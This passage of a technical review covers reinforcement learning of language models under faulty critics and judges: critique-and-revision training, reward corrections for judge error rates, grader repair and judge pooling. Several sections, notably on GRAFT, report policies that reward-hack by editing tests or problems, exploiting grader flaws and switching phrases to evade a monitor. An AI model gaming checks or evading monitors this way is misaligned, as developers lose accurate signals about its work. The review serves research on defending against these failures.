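| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.8% (67.6%) | 78.8% (79.4%) | 59.5% (68.7%) |
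| CTRL | 53.9% (71.4%) | 81.4% (83.4%) | 65.0% (71.7%) |
| Critique-RL, two stages | 58.4% (85.2%) | 87.7% (90.4%) | 65.8% (78.1%) |

The critic trained on examples lowered accuracy on AQuA, a multiple-choice math test, by 3.9 points, so the harm in the base-rate example happens in practice. The two-stage critic did best on all three tests, but it beat CTRL by less than one point on AQuA. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

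Rewarding correct judgment seems to matter more than the order of the stages. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, accuracy after revision was 48.6% with both stages and 47.6% with only the second stage, which rewards correct judgment. Removing that reward and the drift penalty from the second stage lowered the critic's judging accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%.

Wrong judgments still lowered accuracy after this training. Using an answer key to show the 7-billion-parameter critic whether each answer was right raised accuracy after revision from 58.4% to 63.1% on MATH and from 65.7% to 78.3% on AQuA.

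### Training the policy on its own revisions

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds revisions to group-relative training. The policy writes several answers to a question, and a grader scores and critiques each one. If at least one answer is correct, training continues as usual. If all of them are wrong, the policy uses the critiques to revise each answer, and the grader scores the revisions. The policy then trains on the original answers and a few of the revisions, with correct revisions selected first. This can add a correct answer to a group that would otherwise have given the policy no training signal.

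If the scores are right, revising only when every answer has failed also avoids the base-rate problem, because there are no good answers for the revision to make worse.

The table shows the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on eight math and science tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| GRPO, scores only | 41.2% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant with scores only | 42.7% |
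| Critique-GRPO: "The generated solution is incorrect" | 44.6% |
| Critique-GRPO: the same, plus the correct final answer | 45.3% |
| Critique-GRPO: step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 47.1% |

The policy gained 2.5 points more from full critiques than from only being told that it was wrong. The method also gives extra weight to words in the revisions that the policy would have been unlikely to write. Adding this step raised the average from 44.0% to 47.1%.

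About 3.7 points of the 4.4-point lead over Dr. GRPO come from two competition tests with only 70 problems in total, so the lead is less reliable than it looks. A larger Qwen3 model averaged 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques, compared with 68.3% with the standard step-by-step critiques and 63.8% with GRPO.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also train the policy to give its revised answer on the first attempt. They calculate each revision's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the first answers, rather than the mean reward of the revisions. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and the critiques lead to eight correct revisions. Every revision would have an advantage of zero if the baseline were the revisions' own mean, but the first answers' mean is 0.25, so each revision has an advantage of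 +0.75 and the policy can learn from it.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way, with critiques from a much larger Qwen model, solved 80% of logic puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 37% after GRPO. On MATH-500 the gain was much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8%. A policy rewarded for both attempts, but not taught to give the revised answer on the first attempt, solved only 35% of the puzzles; it had learned to use critiques but still needed them.

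In a second method, Song and colleagues train the policy to predict the critique of its own answer. This worked even better on the puzzles (88%) and on MATH-500 (56.7%). However, the prediction loss treats true and false critiques alike, so the policy also learns to reproduce the critic's mistakes. Similarly, models that train with critiques in their prompts may learn to follow a critique even when it is wrong, according to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

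Other methods filter the critiques or the results. Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if it leads to a correct revision and passes a second check for relevance. Training on these critiques raised IFEval accuracy from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but had fallen to 39.3% by the end of training. *CAST* (2026) applies the critique-and-revision loop to agents that use software tools. A critic reviews each action before the agent takes it, the agent revises the rejected ones, and only successful attempts become training data.

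### What a critique carries that a score does not

A score measures how good an answer is, but a critique can also identify the faulty step and explain the fault. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured the value of this extra information. They showed a model a correct solution and had it calculate the probability of each word in its own wrong answer. The probabilities hardly changed at the mistake, which suggests that the solution wasn't enough for the model to locate it. When they showed the model a critique by GPT-5.2 instead, the probabilities dropped at the mistake.

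The researchers then separated the two parts of each critique. The quotation from the answer mainly showed the model where the mistake was, and the explanation mainly moved it away from the wrong continuation.

A critic can fail to locate a mistake or fail to explain what is wrong. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage close to a known mistake in 57% to 67% of the wrong answers it reviewed, while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reviewing its own work did so in 18% to 21%. On one puzzle, the Qwen model listed five "errors" but described the reasoning in each as correct.

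Imperfect critiques can still be useful. In a short training run on 320 logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% on larger puzzles without critiques, 60.6% with critiques by GPT-5-mini and 59.3% with its own. These critics had the correct solution and saw only wrong answers, so they could not mistakenly reject a correct one.

### Which errors get through

The same mistake by a critic can have different effects depending on whether the policy learns from the score or from the text.

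| Critic's mistake | Effect through the score | Effect through the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a flaw | Rewards the bad answer | Leaves the bad answer unrevised |
| Invents a flaw in a good answer | Penalizes the good answer | Can turn the good answer into a bad one |
| Rejects a bad answer for a false reason | None, since the verdict is right | Can misdirect the revision |
| Is equally harsh on every answer | Cancels out within the group | Prompts needless revisions |

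Scoring the revisions can keep many of the critique's errors out of the training data, but only those the grader recognizes. In the example with 90% good answers, the policy revises 195 answers, and 39% of the revisions are bad. If the same critic checks the revisions and its new mistakes are independent of the old ones, 23% of those it accepts are still bad. The actual share is likely to be higher, because a policy that follows a false critique changes its answer to fit the critic's mistake. An answer key would remove every revision with a wrong final answer. In the version of Critique-GRPO that uses a model as the grader, the verdict at the end of the critique also sets the reward, so a single mistake can affect both the revision and its score.

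## What reduces the harm from critic errors?

The right remedy depends on the kind of error. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for random errors, and a second check can recover good answers that the first one rejected. Errors that the policy can exploit are harder to handle, and the most effective defenses require either a trusted grader or control over which of the model's parameters are updated on suspicious answers.

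In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies tested a defense against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

| Problem | Remedy | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Correct the reward using known error rates | In training |
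| Uncertain verdicts | Leave doubtful answers out of the update | In training |
| False rejects | Get a second opinion on rejected answers | In training |
| Invented and missed flaws | Have the critic name one flaw and check it independently | In training |
| Exploitable false accepts | Test and repair the grader beforehand | On fixed cases and toy optimizers |
| Exploitable false accepts | Retrain the judge on answers that fooled it | In training |
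| Exploitable false accepts | Use a trusted grader at intervals | In training |
| Exploitable false accepts | Confine what the model learns from detected cheating (GRAFT) | In training, with simple rules as monitors |
| Errors that differ between judges | Pool several judges | On fixed data only |

### Correcting for known error rates

Random errors change the average reward in a predictable way, so a developer can reverse the change. With a false-accept rate *a* and a false-reject rate *b*, a bad answer earns *a* on average and a good one earns *a* + *J*. Subtracting *a* and dividing by *J* gives a corrected reward

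$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{J}, \qquad J = 1 - a - b$$

that averages 0 for bad answers and 1 for good ones. El Mansouri and colleagues adapted this formula from research on learning with wrong labels, and Cai and colleagues derived a similar "backward" correction.

For the judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, *J* is 0.7. An accepted answer now gets 0.8/0.7, or 1.143, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7, or −0.286. The averages come out as intended:

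- good answers: 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1
- bad answers: 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0

GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's spread. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the divisor to an estimate of the spread that perfect verdicts would have. If a quarter of the answers are good, the corrected rewards have a variance of about 0.478 in large groups, of which 0.291 comes from the judge's mistakes and 0.187 is the variance of perfect verdicts. The new divisor raises the gap between the advantages of good and bad answers from 1.45 to 2.31, the same as with a perfect judge.

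El Mansouri and colleagues tested these error rates by training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school math. The model reached 78.4% with true verdicts, 75.7% with faulty verdicts and 77.9% with the full correction. Correcting only the reward gave 75.4%, about the same as no correction, which is expected if GRPO cancels the reward correction.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the spread, needs only the reward correction. If the developer uses the same error rates for every prompt, the correction just multiplies the reward's part of each update by 1/*J*, or 1.43 in the example. Raising the learning rate and weakening the drift penalty would have the same effect. Egashira and colleagues likewise describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

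The method also helped with real judges. Correcting for the errors of AceMath-7B-RM, which rejects many correct answers, raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. A policy's own mistakes are probably harder to spot than altered numbers, so the estimated false-accept rate may be too low.

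Cai and colleagues also propose a "forward" correction that needs only the false-reject rate, *b*. One way to apply it is to weight accepted answers by *b* and rejected answers by *b* − 1. The average weight is then 0 for good answers and −*J* for bad ones, so the update pushes the policy away from bad answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimate *b* during training by sending about 10% of a checker's rejections to a small model. When the false rejects depended on an answer's format, this raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, their corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points.

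### Where the correction breaks down

The correction amplifies noise, and more so as *J* shrinks. For a bad answer, the standard deviation of the corrected reward is

$$\frac{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{J}$$

For the judge in the example, the corrected reward on bad answers has a standard deviation of 0.57. A judge that accepts 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones has a *J* of 0.1. Its corrected rewards are +5 and −5, with a standard deviation of 5 on bad answers, so training needs about 77 times as many bad answers to average out the noise equally well.

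The error rates also become harder to estimate as *J* shrinks. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that *J* can be estimated reliably from a number of labeled answers that grows with 1/*J*². For an estimate within 10% of the true value, at 95% confidence, their formula gives about 1,800 good and 1,800 bad answers when *J* is 0.7, and about 88,000 of each when *J* is 0.1.

Their experiments show the same limit. With a *J* of 0.1, the correction raised the small Qwen3 model's accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%, still far below the 74.3% it reached with true verdicts. Sampling more answers may not make up the difference either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that two small Qwen2.5 models trained on noisy verdicts stayed behind even with many more answers per prompt.

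A more basic problem is that the correction can't change which answers score highest. It assumes that all bad answers to a prompt are equally likely to pass. If the answer key contains the policy's own mistake, that mistake still scores higher than the correct answer after the rewards are rescaled. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong keys of this kind even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. Rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked.

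For the same reason, the correction can't remove an exploitable error. If a certain opening phrase always gets bad answers accepted, a bad answer with that phrase has a corrected reward of 1.14, above the average of 1 for good answers, so training still reinforces the phrase.

A developer can also leave doubtful verdicts out of the update. In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) accept a verdict when the grader is confident, ask a second grader when it is less certain, and otherwise skip the answer. They choose the thresholds on labeled data so that few of the remaining updates push the policy in the wrong direction. When they trained a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system kept 41% of the updates, and 7.0% of these were harmful, compared with about 9.6% if the same number had been picked at random. That is a modest gain for discarding more than half of the updates, and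 the developer has to set the thresholds again whenever the policy or the grader changes.

### Second opinions on rejected answers

A checker that compares answers with a key errs mostly by rejecting correct ones, so a second grader can focus on the rejections. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for this. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers in an audit were correct. During training, the model graded only the answers that the checker had rejected. Adding the model raised the policy's average score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

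A second opinion of this kind removes false rejects but can add false accepts. Suppose the second grader recovers a share *c* of the good answers that the checker rejected and wrongly accepts a share *d* of the bad ones. *J* then changes by

$$bc - (1-a)\,d$$

Adding a second grader to the rule-based checker on MATH-500 would raise *J* from 0.90 to 0.93 if the grader recovered 80% of the false rejects and accepted 5% of the wrong answers. But a grader that accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers, as the LLM judge did on the same problems, would lower *J* to 0.66 even if it recovered every false reject. TinyV doesn't report its model's false-accept rate, but the policy improved, which suggests that recovering correct answers helped more than accepting wrong ones hurt.

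Sending the second grader only the answers that the checker rejects doesn't protect it from exploitation, because a meaningless answer fails the checker and so always reaches the second grader. This is how the policies trained by Huang and colleagues could exploit their specially trained judge. Their more successful combination of a checker and a judge increased training time by 25.7%.

### Checking the critic's claim

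An invented flaw does no harm if something other than the critic decides whether the flaw exists. For mathematical proofs, the meta-verifier, a second model, makes that decision. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, 2025) uses an outside check and trains the critic and the policy against each other.

The policy writes an answer, and the critic names the criterion that the answer is most likely to fail. In a biography this might be a date, and in a program it might be the result for an unusual input. An outside check then tests only that criterion. If the answer fails, the critic wins, and if the answer passes, the policy wins. In symbols, training looks for

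$$\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y,k)\big]$$

where *k* is the criterion that the critic names for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *v* is 1 if the check finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not.

In this setup, if the critic invents a flaw in a good answer, the check finds nothing wrong, so the critic loses the point and the answer keeps its reward. A bad answer still gets through if the critic misses a real flaw. Unlike a fixed judge, though, the critic can adapt, because it keeps training alongside the policy and is rewarded for finding any kind of flaw that begins to get past it.

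The method also requires less checking. If eight biographies each contain 20 factual claims, checking every claim takes 160 lookups, while checking only the one the critic picks from each biography takes eight. On factual writing and code generation, *RLAC* reports better results than competing methods with much less verification. Further tests showed that training the critic against the policy was essential to the gains.

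The outside check has to be reliable because its mistakes directly affect the reward. The researchers tested the approach only on the two tasks, where a lookup or a program run can settle most claims. They expect it to extend to stories and scientific writing, but no comparable check can settle whether a story is engaging.

### Repairing the grader

Finding an exploitable error takes the least work before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) runs a grader and a stricter version of it on deliberately faulty answers, then examines those that only the original accepts. A simple math checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers in the test. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more exactly reduced it to zero. For code, the most useful changes were checking the values a program returns instead of the text it prints, and adding hidden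 tests.

Ray built both the faulty answers and the stricter graders, so the zero applies only to these cases. He also used toy optimizers to test how errors spread, rather than training a language model. Strictness can also reduce the number of answers a checker is able to read. One strict open-source checker could read only 76 of 100 test answers, while a looser one could read 90.

Sampling the policy's own answers can show where repairs matter most. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang could use 16 samples per task to predict which gaps in the unit tests would let wrong programs earn rewards. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these undeserved rewards.

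A developer can retrain an LLM judge on the kinds of answer that fool it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for text that a judge wrongly accepted, labeled it as wrong and fine-tuned the judge on it. Across ten GRPO runs, the average number of false accepts fell from 655 to 42. The retraining also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge on two sets of problems.

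A new search still found other text that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a policy that trains for longer or explores more widely might find it too. Retraining the judge regularly during policy training, with fresh examples from the current policy, is therefore more convincing than retraining it once beforehand. Retraining can also make a judge easier to exploit even as it becomes more accurate, as Huang and colleagues found.

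### How often a trusted grader is needed

Occasional scores from a trusted grader can keep a training run improving when it would otherwise level off, but preventing a collapse takes many more of them. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic experiments by replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals.

| Outcome with the faulty grader alone | Perfect grader every 10 steps | Perfect grader every 2 steps |
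|---|---|---|
| Accuracy levels off too low | Mostly recovers, after a delay | Mostly recovers, after a delay |
| Accuracy collapses | Still collapses, slightly later | No collapse |

With 256 answers per step and 500 steps, a full run produces 128,000 answers. The perfect grader scores 12,800 of them when used every 10 steps and 64,000 when used every two. Avoiding a collapse therefore still required the perfect grader to score half of the answers.

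In most cases the policy kept the behavior that fooled the faulty grader and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader ended up accepting everything, so from then on the policy learned only from the perfect grader's steps. A developer who can get that many trusted scores might do about as well by training on them alone.

The leftover behavior is harmless if it is a stock opening word, but it would matter more if it were flattery or a false claim of having checked the work. Real trusted graders also make mistakes, which this experiment leaves out.

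### GRAFT: learning the cheating in removable parameters

Developers often add a *monitor*, a program or model that flags suspected cheating, and lower the reward of flagged answers. This can teach the policy to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simple questions such as "What color is a banana?". A faulty reward gives a bonus for words like "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". A policy that loses reward for flagged answers learns to write "indeed" every time.

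Their alternative, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from an answer. The work comes from researchers at the MATS program, Stanford, FAR AI and Anthropic, and training proceeds as follows:

1. The developer adds two small sets of new parameters, called *adapters*, to a model whose existing parameters stay fixed. One adapter is for wanted behavior and the other for unwanted behavior.
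2. The policy writes its answers with both adapters switched on.
3. An unflagged answer updates both adapters. A flagged answer updates only the one for unwanted behavior, at double strength. The doubling keeps the total push toward flagged behavior about the same, so the monitor doesn't act as a hidden penalty.
4. In separate training, usually on tasks that don't allow cheating, the policy uses only the adapter for wanted behavior and learns to work without the other one.
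5. After training, the developer removes the adapter for unwanted behavior.

In the largest reinforcement learning test, Qwen3-8B solved number puzzles by editing a program, and could cheat by changing the test or the problem. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating. Penalizing that kind eliminated it, but the policy cheated in another way on about 26% of problems. With GRAFT, the policy cheated on up to 38% of problems during training and on 1.6% after the removal, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. In a version where cheating was impossible, it also solved roughly 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model.

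Removing an adapter isn't enough by itself. When both adapters learned from every answer, the policy still cheated on about 22% of problems after the researchers removed one.

Undetected cheating never spread in this test, probably because a policy that already earns full reward from detected cheating has little to gain from a different kind. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some smaller tests the policy kept producing undetected cheating and GRAFT still reduced it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the adapter for unwanted behavior may learn cheating in general, leaving the other adapter less to learn from the examples the monitor misses. They consider their evidence for this weak.

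The researchers also tried a version without reinforcement learning, in which Qwen3-32B imitated recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and they labeled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt the benefit was unclear, because models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of the 99 test tasks.

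GRAFT has several weaknesses. If the policy learns to cheat on every problem, it no longer produces honest solutions to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the adapter that the developer removes. GRAFT policies often did worse on the intended task than policies trained with a penalty. When only half of the puzzle prompts allowed cheating, a simpler method called *inoculation prompting* worked equally well. It uses a special prompt to elicit the unwanted behavior during training and drops that prompt afterwards.

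The monitors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple rules, and the researchers chose tasks on which penalties were known to backfire. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) also stress that the experiments used small models in the accompanying post, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. An LLM judge might miss cheating in less regular ways than these rules, and nobody has yet tested GRAFT with one in reinforcement learning.

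Another method also leaves the grader unchanged. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reduced an answer's advantage when the policy's internal activity resembled a known pattern of cheating. A small Phi model's cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

### Pooling judges

Pooling judges' verdicts works well in theory if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote then accepts 97% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, which raises *J* from 0.70 to 0.87. Requiring all three to accept would reduce the share of bad answers accepted to 0.8%, but also reject 27% of good ones. If the judges always make the same mistakes, *J* stays at 0.70 under either rule.

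Real judges are closer to the second case, since the panel of nine was worth about two independent judges. Gupta and Joshi report that weighting the judges' votes to account for shared errors closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and a panel of independent judges. In another study, however, a different method beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study trained a policy on the pooled verdicts.

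Pooling also offers little protection against an exploitable error that all the judges share. A second judge may be more useful in another role, such as a GRAFT monitor or a reference grader.

### When to stop and what to measure

Developers can stop training when the training judge's score keeps rising but the reference grader's doesn't. The simplest way is to save the policy at regular intervals, score each version with both graders on the same held-out prompts, and keep the version with the highest score from the reference grader.

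Stopping training keeps the progress made so far but doesn't repair the judge, so the developer still has to fix the error before training further. Stopping also fails when the policy fools both graders, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, so someone has to read a sample of the answers too. Automated detectors can help. Gupta and Joshi report that one detector's score rose from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect, when it compared ten attempts at once. It still missed most cases in which the cheating depended on the meaning of the code.

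The most informative measurements are the judge's two error rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. Overall accuracy can hide a serious problem, because it depends on how many answers are good:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are good | 25% | 90% |
| Good answers accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Bad answers accepted | 20% | 80% |
| Judge's accuracy | 82.5% | 87.5% |
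| *J* | 0.70 | 0.15 |

In this invented example, the judge appears to have improved but now accepts most of the bad answers. A rising false-accept rate can mean that the policy has found a flaw in the judge or that the policy's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A falling false-reject rate often means that the policy has learned which formats the judge recognizes.

Measuring the false-accept rate takes more grading as the policy improves, because bad answers become rarer. To estimate a rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs around 250 bad answers. To find that many, a trusted grader has to check about 330 answers if three quarters of them are bad, but about 2,500 if only a tenth are.

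Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the judge's exact version and settings, the results of several training runs, and both the best and the final version of the policy.
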